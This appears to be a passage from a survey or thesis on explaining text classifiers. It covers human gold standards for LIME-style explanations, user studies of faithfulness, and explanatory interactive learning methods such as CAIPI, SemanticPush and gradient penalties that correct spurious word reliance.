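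The experts saw the text and its topic but no machine-generated explanation. Showing people an explanation to rate or edit is easier, but Mohseni and Ragan point out that it may bias them towards what they have just seen. The resulting judgement also applies only to that explanation, whereas independent marks can be used to evaluate any number of explainers.

Mohseni and Ragan tested their benchmark only on its images, where LIME's highlighted regions had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), Poerner and colleagues later used the benchmark as the ground truth to compare word-level and sentence-level explanations. The benchmark has only two topics, so it can't show how well an explainer works with many classes. Its annotators were also asked to mark words that reveal the topic, not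 words that separate it from a named alternative. Eberle and colleagues found with the biographies that people mark fewer words when they have an alternative in mind.

Marking is slow, so larger collections use fewer annotators per text. Brandl and Eberle describe a set of 989 news articles about forced labour that had two annotators, but only 100 of the articles were marked by both. Their marks on those 100 had an average overlap of 0.73. The gold standard for the other 889 comes from a single annotator.

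Agreement between annotators can be much lower than that. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark 520 passages that might support or refute claims about climate change, and the average kappa between two annotators was 0.36. Muscato and colleagues examined 20,000 social media posts that three annotators each had labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. The average Jaccard index between two annotators' marks was 0.35. For Brazilian comments that two experts had labelled as offensive or not, the index was 0.67. A third class gives annotators another way to disagree, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

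One of those posts attacks liberals over immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech, and both marked "illegal". The third called it offensive and marked "idiot", which the other two did not. A gold standard based on majority vote keeps "illegal" and drops "idiot". If a classifier labelled the post offensive because of "idiot", an explanation that correctly named that word would lose points. Keeping every word that any annotator marked would avoid this but would mix reasons for two different classes.

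Disagreement between people also limits how high a score we should expect from an explainer. If the words two careful people highlight overlap by only 0.35, an explainer that overlaps with one of them by 0.40 performs as well as a person, even though 0.40 looks low.

### Words taken from a reference model

Building a gold standard from a reference model takes very little work by comparison. For the correction experiments, Kiefer trained a logistic regression on all the labelled documents and selected the most relevant 10% of words for each class. A document's gold standard consists of the words selected for its correct class that appear in the document.

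Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, uses a similar method but ranks the words separately for each document:

contribution of a word = its TF-IDF value in the document × its coefficient for the class

Words with a positive contribution support the class, and words with a negative contribution count against it. This distinction keeps the sign of each contribution, which explanatory accuracy does not take into account.

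The drawback is that such a model gives weight to any word that predicts the class. In the newsgroup messages that Ribeiro and colleagues studied, the word "Posting" appeared almost only in the atheism class. A logistic regression trained on them would probably give "Posting" a large weight and so put it in the gold standard. An explainer would then gain points for listing a word that no person would call a reason, and a simulated annotator using this gold standard would mark it as correct. The regression also misclassifies some texts. Kiefer's reference models had F1 scores of 0.85 for AG News and 0.80 for the ten largest Reuters classes, where 1 is perfect.

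Agreement with a reference model also doesn't establish faithfulness, because the classifier under test may use other words. Patil compared the regression's words with prose explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, and warns that overlap shows only that an explanation mentions predictive words. A removal test on AG News supports this warning. The language model's accuracy was 84.8% after deleting the regression's top supporting words and 85.4% after deleting random words, so the regression's most important words mattered little more to the language model than random ones.

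The gold standard describes the correct class, so if LIME explains the predicted class and the prediction is wrong, a faithful explanation will often not match the gold standard. As training continues and more predictions are right, explanatory accuracy can rise simply because more explanations are about the correct class.

### Why plausible and faithful explanations differ

As document 9 showed, a faithful list can still look wrong to a person. A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, while people draw on what they know about the subject. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the example of classifiers that should recognise arguments but rely on the vocabulary of particular topics. A person would mark the words that make a passage an argument, such as "therefore" and "because".

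Even good human reasons may not be enough for a classifier to predict the right label. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) used passages that medical experts had picked out of patients' reports as evidence of the primary cancer site. When a classifier read only these passages, it predicted the wrong site from some of them. Those passages are poor descriptions of how the classifier uses the full report, even though they may be excellent reasons for the diagnosis.

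Muscato and colleagues measured both properties on the social media posts. They compared ten classifiers based on BERT, most of them trained in different ways to focus on the words people marked, and used each classifier's attention weights as its explanation. They measured plausibility by how highly the explanation ranked the marked words (the area under the precision-recall curve) and faithfulness by a form of comprehensiveness that drops words according to their weights. The classifier with the most plausible explanations (0.798) had the lowest comprehensiveness (0.386), while the one with the least plausible explanations (0.239) had the second-highest (0.578). Raw comprehensiveness scores aren't strictly comparable between classifiers, and each classifier had only one training run, so the exact order means little. But these results give no sign that plausibility could be used as a substitute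 for faithfulness.

Large language models can also list the words behind their own answers. Brandl and Eberle asked four models to do this and compared the lists with human marks. On short sentences from film reviews, agreement (kappa) was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and it depended heavily on text length and task difficulty. Gradient-based attributions for the same models tended to emphasise formatting and structural elements instead. No person would mark those as reasons, but the models may still respond to them.

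### Can people predict the classifier's output?

An explanation that shows people how a classifier works should help them predict what it will do, including when it will be wrong. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, tested this with a small neural network and two tasks: positive and negative film reviews, and newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. Crowdworkers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed which class the network had chosen. This table gives the share of correct guesses:

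| How the words were chosen | Film reviews | Newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 85.1% | 79.0% |

Random highlights are a weak comparison because they can mislead. Nguyen deliberately included many texts that the network had misclassified. Someone who ignored the highlights and always named a text's true class would have matched the network's prediction about 62% of the time on the reviews and 69% on the messages. Compared with that, LIME's highlights helped a lot with the reviews but added only about seven percentage points with the messages.

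Nguyen then checked whether explanations with better removal scores led to more correct guesses, using AOPC over the first ten deleted words. For film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.15 when the network was right and 0.29 to 0.37 when it was wrong. Workers can guess a correct prediction just by reading the review, which would explain the lower correlation. For newsgroup messages, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.34, depending on the type of prediction. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, but most are weaker than that. In a regression on the film reviews, AOPC, the network's confidence and the type of prediction together accounted for only 13% of the variation in workers' accuracy.

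Large differences in faithfulness did matter. When Nguyen replaced eight of the top ten words with random ones, average AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04. Correct guesses fell from 94% to 74% for positive reviews that the network had classified correctly, and from 73% to 52% for those it had misclassified as negative. With only two words replaced, accuracy on the misclassified positive reviews didn't fall. Removal scores can therefore help identify a bad explanation, but a small lead over a competing explainer may make no difference to users.

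Some explanations failed because they were faithful to a classifier that relied on unexpected words. In one message from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "proofs". All of them were more common in the Christianity group, and deleting a few changed the prediction. But most people don't associate "mail" with Christianity, and the workers, who could see that the message was about atheism, guessed the classifier's prediction wrong. Nguyen suggests also showing words that count against the prediction, or how often each word occurs in each class.

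### Different tasks, different winners

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, found that the best explainer depends on what people need to do. They tested nine explainers on a neural network that classified product reviews as positive or negative, and on another that sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. There were 488 participants and three tasks:

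- **Choosing the better network.** People saw a text with highlights from two networks, one of them deliberately worse, and chose the more reasonable one.
- **Guessing the predicted class.** People saw only the top three words or phrases, without the text, for a prediction the network was confident about.
- **Guessing the true class.** The network was unsure. People saw its class probabilities and the evidence for and against its prediction, again without the text.

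In each task, the network had misclassified half of the texts. A confident correct answer scored 1 and a hesitant one 0.5, and wrong answers scored the same with a minus sign. Each cell gives the average for reviews, then for abstracts:

| Explainer | Better network | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation (phrases) | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.17 |
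| Decision trees (phrases) | −0.05, −0.13 | 0.64, 0.51 | 0.10, −0.11 |
| Random words | 0.02, −0.11 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.01 |

LIME was the best of the nine at conveying the predicted class, and it did nearly as well when the prediction was wrong (0.64 for both reviews and abstracts). This helps people see what the network did, but it is less useful for deciding whether to believe the network, because LIME can find persuasive words for the wrong class. When people guessed the true class of reviews that the network had misclassified, they mostly followed its mistake, averaging −0.45 with LIME's words and −0.43 with random ones.

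No explainer scored above 0.12 at revealing the worse network. This is discouraging for correction, since a person has to notice a bad reason before removing it. But the test was hard. The worse review network had only been trained less, so its reasons may not have looked obviously bad, and the people judging the reviews barely agreed with one another.

Going from two classes to three seems to have made the decision trees less useful as explainers. They were among the best for guessing the true class of reviews (two classes) and among the worst for abstracts (three). They produced only about two phrases per explanation, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that this may be too little to choose between three fields that are more alike than praise and complaint.

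### Kiefer's two studies of topicLIME

Kiefer's topicLIME, which deletes and reports groups of related words, had better fidelity scores than LIME. Contrary to Kiefer's expectations, people did not prefer its explanations or predict the classifier's output better with them.

In the preference study, 27 people read ten Reuters documents, each with its predicted class and two bar charts, one of single words and one of word groups, covering the same number of words. People chose the chart that better helped them understand the prediction. On average, 53.3% chose the groups, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. People who chose the groups were more likely to say that they generally liked seeing related words together. Kiefer concludes that tastes differ and that a system should offer both formats.

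The prediction study removed the difference in format by showing both explainers' words as plain lists. It had 29 participants, six of whom had taken part in the preference study. After a short training phase, each person read 15 short documents and chose which of four classes the classifier would predict for each. Five documents came with LIME's words, five with topicLIME's and five with no explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference to people's accuracy (p = 0.75) or confidence (p = 0.45).

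Kiefer points to a ceiling effect, in which people did so well without an explanation that there was little left to improve. The study's design made this likely because the classifier had been right about every document, so anyone who could recognise a report about cocoa or sugar could predict its output. Nguyen's results suggest that misclassified documents would have been a much better test.

The study also had only about 145 answers for each condition. If people were right 90% of the time without an explanation, it could reliably have detected only a rise to about 98% or more. Higher fidelity scores brought no measurable benefit to these people on this task, but the study was too small to show that topicLIME's words are no better than LIME's, or that explanations are useless.

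*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used a design that partly avoids the problem. Its participants classified 20 AG News articles without help, then used an explanation to predict the model's output. The experimenters picked articles on which the models were right only 80% to 90% of the time, so participants could not predict every output just by classifying the articles correctly.

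### How much faithfulness do people notice?

A controlled experiment suggests that small gains in faithfulness may not help users, even without a ceiling effect. For *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented a time-series classifier, so they knew which part of each curve determined its class. They showed 200 people curves with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighting on that part. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the classifier's output for 20 new curves. They did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

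People had no subject knowledge to help them with the curves, as they would with a news report, so they had to rely on the highlights. Even with perfect highlights, only some people predicted well above chance. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier was using, so a correct prediction is imperfect evidence of understanding. It is uncertain how far these results apply to text, because readers of a word list know what the words mean and can use that knowledge to fill gaps, which they can't do with a highlighted curve.

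Word lists may leave out too much. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people who judged explanations from a fake-review detector found highlighted words insufficient on their own. They asked for fewer highlights, with notes on why each word mattered. Better prose alone may not help, though. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how well a language model, standing in for a person, could predict another model's answers from different explanations. Rewriting the most important evidence as fluent text improved the predictions only very slightly, while giving whole sentences from the source helped considerably more.

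## How does a person's correction of an explanation change the classifier?

Striking a word from an explanation changes the classifier only if a developer uses that correction in training. The developer can add training documents in which the word is missing, or change the loss function to penalise reliance on the word. With either method, the corrections usually come from someone who is already labelling documents for the classifier.

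### Active learning

Labelling takes time, so active learning starts with a few labelled documents and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The developer first trains a classifier on the labelled documents. In each round, a selection rule picks one document from the pool, a person labels it, and the developer retrains the classifier with the new label. Kiefer and colleagues started with 1% of each collection labelled, kept 79% as the pool and 20% for testing, and ran 200 rounds. For the ten largest Reuters classes, the labelled set grew from about 79 documents to about 279.

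They chose documents by uncertainty sampling, which picks the document with the highest value of:

uncertainty(x) = 1 − P(ŷ | x)

Here ŷ is the class with the highest probability. A document with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an uncertainty of 0.60, and one with 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 has an uncertainty of 0.10. The person labels the first document, because the classifier is more likely to be wrong about it and its label would improve the classifier more.

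In ordinary active learning, the person sees only the document, so they can't tell if the classifier has learned to rely on a spurious feature, such as the format of message headers.

### Adding explanations to the loop

EluciDebug, an email sorter from 2015, showed users which words its classifier used to tell work emails from personal ones, and let them raise or lower those words' weights directly. This was possible because the classifier was Naive Bayes, a simple model with one readable weight for each word and class. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug as the first system of this kind.

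Teso and Kersting's explanatory interactive learning is meant to work with any classifier. In each round, the person sees a document, the predicted class and a local explanation, and can correct both the class and the explanation. If the prediction is right for the right reasons, the person has nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct class, as in ordinary active learning. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the person marks the irrelevant words in the explanation.

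Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier correctly identified a message about atheism, but it relied on the irrelevant words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A label alone would have confirmed the prediction without correcting that reliance. The prediction for document 9, by contrast, is wrong.

Teso and Kersting (2018) warn in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an earlier version of their paper, that a classifier trained on very few documents can produce arbitrarily bad explanations, which may draw the person's attention to the wrong parts of the text. They suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds, although those rounds also offer many mistakes to correct.

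The selection rule also determines which explanations the person sees. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, made an artificial dataset of 100 red points in 25 small clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. After training on about ten points, the classifier recognised only a few of the red clusters and confidently labelled the others blue. Uncertainty sampling then kept choosing points around the clusters the classifier already recognised. Someone who watched the predictions and explanations improve there could easily believe that the classifier worked well everywhere.

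The same could happen with a small class of news reports. If a classifier confidently labels every report about coffee as "trade", uncertainty sampling may never select one for correction. Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing the person a summary of the whole classifier and letting them choose the next document, which takes them more effort.

### CAIPI step by step

Teso and Kersting's CAIPI turns corrections into extra training documents. One round works like this:

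1. The selection rule picks a document x from the pool.
2. The classifier predicts a class ŷ.
3. LIME explains the prediction with at most k words.
4. The person gives the correct class. If the prediction was right, the person also marks the irrelevant words in the explanation.
5. The program makes counterexamples, which are copies of x with the marked words changed or removed and the class label unchanged.
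6. The program moves x to the labelled set and adds the counterexamples.
7. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged set.

The correction in step 4 is the set

C = {j : |wⱼ| > 0 and the person considers word j irrelevant}

where wⱼ is LIME's weight for word j. In the general version of CAIPI, the program makes c copies for each marked word, each with only that word changed, so three marked words and c = 5 give 15 counterexamples. With images, the program can fill the marked pixels with random colours, and every copy is different. With text, the usual change is to delete the word, and deleting the same word five times gives five identical copies.

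For their own text experiment, Teso and Kersting adapted a method from *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). In the original method, annotators highlighted the evidence for each label, and the researchers used the highlights to train a classifier from fewer documents. Teso and Kersting's version used only the words that LIME had wrongly listed as relevant.

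### Why the word's weight falls

A small example shows how a counterexample changes a linear classifier. Suppose a message about atheism contains one relevant word, "atheist", and one irrelevant word, "Posting". The classifier's score for the message is the sum of the two words' weights, a + b. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give each training message in the class a score of at least 1. (A real one also has a constant and allows some errors.)

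With only this message, the condition is a + b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights are a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The counterexample lacks "Posting", so it adds the condition a ≥ 1. The smallest weights are now a = 1 and b = 0. "Posting" loses all its weight because a = 1 meets both conditions without it.

Teso and Kersting give a more general form of this argument. An SVM's weights depend only on the training texts that lie exactly on the margin, meaning that their score is exactly 1. If two such texts, x̄₁ and x̄₂, come from the same document, then

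w · x̄₁ = w · x̄₂ = 1, so w · (x̄₁ − x̄₂) = 0

If the two texts differ only in the value of one word, that word's weight has to be zero.

In a logistic regression, the effect is less direct. During training, each document in the class pushes a word's coefficient up by an amount proportional to (1 − p) · x, where p is the document's current probability and x is the word's value. In the counterexample, the value of "Posting" is zero, so the copy doesn't affect that word's coefficient, but it raises the coefficients of the remaining words. As these rise, the original message's probability approaches 1, and the message pushes the coefficient of "Posting" up less. The usual penalty on large coefficients can then pull that coefficient down.

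A counterexample therefore encourages the classifier to predict correctly without a word, but doesn't prevent it from using that word. In Ribeiro and colleagues' collection, nearly every message containing "Posting" is about atheism, and adding copies without the word doesn't change that. To break the link, someone would have to add "Posting" to messages about Christianity. Teso and Kersting found that counterexamples had little effect on one kind of SVM in an artificial image task.

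Changing only one marked word per copy can increase the weights of the marked words. If a message contains "atheist" and all three header words, "Posting", "Host" and "Re", the SVM from the example, trained on this message alone, gives each word a weight of 0.25. Adding three copies, each missing one header word, raises the weight of "atheist" to 0.43, but it also raises the weight of each header word to 0.29, because every copy still contains two of them. Adding one copy that lacks all three instead gives "atheist" a weight of 1 and the header words a weight of 0. For text, deleting all the marked words from the same copy is therefore safer.

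An incomplete correction causes the same problem. If the person marks "Posting" but overlooks "Host", every copy still contains "Host", and the classifier can rely on that word instead. Teso and Kersting's simulated annotators never overlooked a word. Because real annotators will, Teso and Kersting suggest giving the counterexamples less weight in training.

### What CAIPI can't correct

Kiefer and colleagues list several drawbacks of CAIPI. It only lets a person remove words, so someone who notices that the explanation has left out "acquisition" can't point this out. The person also can't ask for a word to count for less without removing it entirely.

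CAIPI also uses explanation corrections only when the prediction is right. For document 9, the person would supply the label "acquisition", and CAIPI would not use the objection to "gold". Kiefer and colleagues suspect that predictions that are right for the wrong reasons are rare in active learning, because the selection rule picks documents that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

With more classes, CAIPI can probably use a smaller share of the corrections to explanations of uncertain predictions, because it can use them only when the prediction is right. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.50, so even the most uncertain predictions are right half the time if the probabilities are accurate. With ten classes, the predicted class can have a probability barely above 0.10, and most such predictions will be wrong.

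Finally, CAIPI, like LIME, removes words without regard to their context. In Kiefer and colleagues' notice about lending rates, a bank adjusts the rates on "its short term discount notes". If a person struck out "term", CAIPI's copy of the notice would contain "its short discount notes", which isn't how news agencies write. Kiefer and colleagues argue that training on such texts can lead to errors on real ones. As with removal tests, the risk is smaller for classifiers that ignore word order, but even they can learn from combinations of words that rarely appear in real documents.

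### Adding words as well as removing them

Kiefer and colleagues first extended CAIPI to handle wrong predictions. When the classifier is wrong, the program generates new documents for the correct class. It builds them from words in the original document that the gold standard lists as evidence for that class. For document 9, these might be "sold", "acquisition" and "consortium".

This lets the person point out missing reasons, but it makes the texts even less natural. Kiefer and colleagues set the length of each counterexample to the average for the collection, which is 60 words for Reuters. If a document contains only five suitable words, a 60-word counterexample repeats each one about 12 times.

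### SemanticPush

The second method, SemanticPush, lets a person correct topics instead of single words. Its explanations come from topicLIME, which gives one weight to each topic, a group of related words. The topic model that defines these groups can also generate text from a mixture of topics by drawing a topic for each word and then drawing the word from that topic. A person can therefore correct the mixture, and the topic model can generate new training documents that match it.

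If the prediction is right but the explanation contains irrelevant topics, SemanticPush deletes those topics' words from the document. It then adds words from topics that are evidence for the class but missing from the explanation.

If the prediction is wrong, SemanticPush generates new documents for both the correct class and the predicted class. For each of the two classes, it compares the explanation with the person's view of every topic in the document:

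| In the explanation, the topic | The person thinks the topic | Change to the topic's share |
|---|---|---|
| counts for the class | counts for the class | none |
| counts against the class | counts against the class | none |
| counts for the class | counts against the class | none |
| counts against the class | counts for the class | raise |
| is missing | counts for the class | raise |
| is present | is irrelevant | set to zero |
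| is missing | is irrelevant | none |

The third row is surprising because nothing changes even though the classifier and the person disagree. Kiefer and colleagues reason that the topic is still important and that its sign would be hard to reverse. But the new document contains as much of the disputed topic as before and carries the label of the class in question, so it could reinforce the mistake.

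To raise a topic, SemanticPush calculates

new share = θ + λ · g + (1 − λ) · θ

where θ is the topic's share of the document, g is its importance for the class according to the gold standard, and λ sets how much the general importance counts compared with the document at hand. The program then rescales all the shares so that they sum to 1. Kiefer and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which makes the raised topics depend mostly on what is typical of the class. They warn that relying only on such general knowledge may produce prototypical documents that teach the classifier little.

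### SemanticPush applied to document 9

Kiefer and colleagues use document 9 to illustrate the method. Their names for its two main topics are "Assets & Deposits", which covers "gold", "consortium" and "mining", and "Merger & Acquisition", which covers "sold" and "acquisition". These are the corrections for each class:

| Topic | New documents for "acquisition" | New documents for "gold" |
|---|---|---|
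| Merger & Acquisition | raise | lower or remove |
| Assets & Deposits | lower or remove | raise |
| Key figures | add | – |
| Foreign exchange | – | add |

Suppose the topic model describes document 9 as 40% "Assets & Deposits", 30% "Merger & Acquisition", 10% "Key figures" and 20% other topics. To make a document for the class "acquisition", SemanticPush sets "Assets & Deposits" to zero. If the importance of "Key figures" is 0.20, its new share is 0.10 + 0.95 · 0.20 + 0.05 · 0.10 = 0.295. "Merger & Acquisition" stays at 0.30 under the rules in the table of changes, because it already counts as evidence for the class in the explanation. Rescaling the shares to sum to 1 then raises it to 0.38. A 60-word document would have about 23 words from "Merger & Acquisition", 22 from "Key figures" and 15 from the other topics.

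The new documents for "gold" are labelled "gold", but document 9 is added to the training set as "acquisition". The classifier therefore gets extra examples of both classes, with the deal words under "acquisition" and the mining words under "gold".

An editor's objection would be slightly different. "Gold" is normally good evidence for the class "gold", but in document 9 the word is mostly part of a company's name. A topic model treats both uses as the same word. SemanticPush even strengthens the link between the word and the class, and relies on the deal words gaining enough weight for the classifier to choose "acquisition" next time.

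The effect of a correction also depends on the quality of the topics. In the notice about lending rates, "federal" and "bank" belong to a topic with the same number as "Assets & Deposits" and almost the same name. If the two are the same topic, the new documents for "gold" will contain banking words that have little to do with gold. In the actual experiments, Kiefer and colleagues used 100 topics and the ten largest Reuters classes, which don't include "gold".

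The generated documents are natural only in that their words tend to occur together. They have no grammar or word order. This is fine for a classifier that only counts words, but it would be a problem for a language model such as BERT. Kiefer and colleagues plan to use BERT to check that the texts make sense. They allowed ten generated counterexamples per round, or up to 2,000 over 200 rounds, so by the end these could outnumber the 279 real documents in the Reuters training set by about seven to one.

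### Penalising the attribution directly

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, correct a classifier without adding any documents. They change the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = right answers + λ₁ · right reasons + λ₂ · sum of squared weights

right answers = −Σₙ log p(correct class of document n)

right reasons = Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₖ)²

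The first and last terms of the loss are standard. The middle term uses the gradient as the explanation. Here, xₙⱼ is the value of word j in document n, pₖ is the probability of class k, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if the person has marked the word as irrelevant in that document and 0 otherwise. The penalty is high when a small change in the value of a marked word would change the log-probabilities a lot, so training makes the classifier less sensitive to that word. Unmarked words and documents add nothing to the penalty, so a person can correct as few explanations as they like.

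Ross and colleagues penalise the classifier for wrong reasons instead of rewarding it for right ones, because a relevant word can properly have a small gradient and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They penalise the marked words instead of deleting them because people make mistakes when marking, and the classifier can still use a penalised word if the evidence for it is strong enough.

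Ross and colleagues recommend increasing the strength of the penalty, λ₁, until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In most of their experiments, this meant a value of 1,000. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one left the classifier no better than chance.

The number of corrections also matters. In one artificial image task, either of two rules gave the right class, but the network always learned the same one. Penalising the network for using that rule made it switch to the other, but only after Ross and colleagues had marked about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When they included marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

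#### What the penalty does with several classes

The formula adds the log-probabilities of all classes, so a mark means the word is irrelevant to every class. A person can't specify that "gold" is a bad reason for one class but a good one for another. Ross and colleagues mention class-specific corrections as a possible extension.

The sum has another consequence. In the earlier three-class example, "company" adds 1 to the scores for "gold" and "acquisition" and nothing to "other", and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For a softmax over linear scores, the derivative inside the penalty is the sum of the word's weights minus the number of classes times their average weighted by probability:

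(1 + 1 + 0) − 3 · (0.665 + 0.245) = −0.73

The square of the derivative is 0.53. If all three probabilities were 1/3, the derivative would be 2 − 3 · (2/3) = 0, so there would be no penalty, even though the word would affect the scores just as much. The penalty is therefore weak on documents where the classifier is undecided between all the classes, and uncertainty sampling tends to choose such documents.

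A correction can also affect more documents than the person intended. A logistic regression uses the same coefficients for every document, so penalising "gold" in document 9 would also weaken it as evidence in reports that really are about the price of gold. A neural network can learn to ignore a word in one context and use it in another, though a few corrections may not be enough to teach it the difference.

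### What each method needs

The methods differ in what the developer must have access to:

| Method | What the person corrects | Correction used when the prediction is wrong? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIPI | Irrelevant words | No | Retraining |
| Extended CAIPI | Irrelevant and missing words | Yes | Retraining |
| SemanticPush | Topics to raise, lower or add | Yes | Retraining and a topic model |
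| Gradient penalty | Irrelevant words | Yes | Gradients and control of the loss |

CAIPI's main advantage is that it works with any classifier the developer can retrain. The penalty doesn't work for XGBoost, the main classifier in Kiefer and colleagues' experiments, because the output of a set of decision trees changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. SemanticPush works with XGBoost but needs a good topic model, which Kiefer and colleagues note takes expertise to build.

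Where gradients are available, they take much less computation than LIME. On newsgroup messages, Ross and colleagues needed 2.59 seconds for a LIME explanation and 0.0005 seconds for a gradient. Teso and colleagues add that the penalty avoids storing extra documents and shortens training, especially for large models.

The penalty may also work better than counterexamples when corrections are incomplete. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on images of handwritten digits. Each training image had a grey square in one corner whose shade indicated the digit, but the squares in the test images were misleading. Without corrections, the network classified 78.9% of the test images correctly. When the corrections covered the whole square, both approaches raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When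 they covered only part of it, the penalty added 19.6 points and counterexamples added only 6.7. The counterexamples still contained the rest of the square, much as a copy without "Posting" still contains "Host". Counterexamples also required considerably more corrections to overcome the effect of the squares.

However, the penalty can improve an explanation more than it improves the classifier. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly explanations still highlighted the square after training with the penalty. In gradient explanations, this fell from 23.1% to 0, but the penalty directly reduces the gradient. In LIME explanations, it fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. An experimenter who checked only the gradient would conclude that the network had stopped using the square. An explanation is therefore better evidence of a correction's effect if it comes from an explainer that was not used in training.

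Developers can also combine the two approaches. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, did this with a network that classified photos of people as male or female. The aim was to make it look at the person instead of the background. They measured the overlap between the explanation and the person's outline on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of their results:

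| Training | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0.316 | 74.6% |
| CAIPI, five copies per photo, confident photos | 0.502 | 66.1% |
| CAIPI, five copies per photo, uncertain photos | 0.229 | 71.2% |
| CAIPI and penalty, one copy per photo, confident photos | 0.487 | 73.3% |

"Confident photos" are those the network had classified correctly with a probability above 90%. The combination achieved nearly the same overlap as CAIPI alone and lost much less accuracy. The difference of 1.3 percentage points from the uncorrected network is about three of the 257 test photos.

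The choice of photos made a large difference to CAIPI. With five copies of each uncertain photo, the explanations were worse than with no corrections. With one or three copies, uncertain photos helped, but less than confident ones. If this also holds for text, uncertainty sampling may be a poor way to choose documents for explanation corrections, even though it is a sensible way to choose documents to label.

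## Do explanations improve when a simulated annotator corrects them?

Researchers have tested CAIPI and SemanticPush mainly with a simulated annotator, a program that stands in for the person. It supplies each document's correct class and takes its corrections from a gold standard. Teso and Kersting found that such corrections improved the explanations of a two-class text classifier. Kiefer and colleagues ran CAIPI with four and ten classes and found no improvement, but they found a small one with SemanticPush.

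### Two classes of newsgroup messages

Teso and Kersting trained a logistic regression to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and used uncertainty sampling to choose which messages to label. They removed headers and footers, kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and reduced these to their stems. A feature-selection procedure then picked about a fifth of the words as the gold standard of relevance. If a message contained k relevant words, LIME listed k words, and the simulated annotator struck out every listed word that was not in the gold standard.

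They scored the explanations with F1. Each explanation had as many words as its gold standard, so F1 equals recall, which Kiefer calls explanatory accuracy. This makes the two sets of experiments easier to compare.

In ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the experiment on ten different splits of the data, the classifier trained with corrections had steadily better explanations than one trained on labels alone, both for the messages chosen by uncertainty sampling and for the test messages, which the annotator never saw. The test messages are the more important evidence, because a correction could change the explanation of one message without affecting the others. Teso and Kersting published the results as curves without a table, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

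Teso and Kersting had removed the message headers from this collection, so the improvement did not depend on the false cues that Ribeiro and colleagues had found there, such as "Posting" and "Host".

### Images with a known right answer

A gold standard for text is always debatable, so Teso and Kersting also used the artificial image task from Ross and colleagues, in which two rules classify every image correctly. Each image is a 5 × 5 grid of pixels in four colours. An image is positive under one rule if its four corners have the same colour, and under the other if the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Every image satisfies both rules or neither, so the rule the annotator has in mind can't be inferred from the labels. The simulated annotator enforced one rule at a time by striking out pixels irrelevant to it.

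Besides scoring LIME's explanations, they looked at the classifier itself, an SVM with one weight for every pair of pixels. They split its weights w into three parts:

w = α₀w₀ + α₁w₁ + remainder

Here w₀ holds the weights of a perfect classifier for the corner rule, and w₁ those of a perfect classifier for the top-row rule. If corrections towards the corner rule work, α₀ should rise relative to α₁.

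The outcome depended on how the SVM penalises large weights. An L2 SVM penalises the sum of their squares, which favours spreading weight over many features. Two weights of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.5, while a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1. An L1 SVM penalises the sum of their absolute values, so the penalty is 1 in both cases and spreading has no advantage. Corrections had little effect on the L2 SVM, which kept using both rules. The L1 SVM tended to learn the top-row rule, which needs fewer features, but moved clearly to the corner rule when the annotator enforced it. When the annotator enforced the top-row rule, the L1 SVM learned it faster than it did without corrections.

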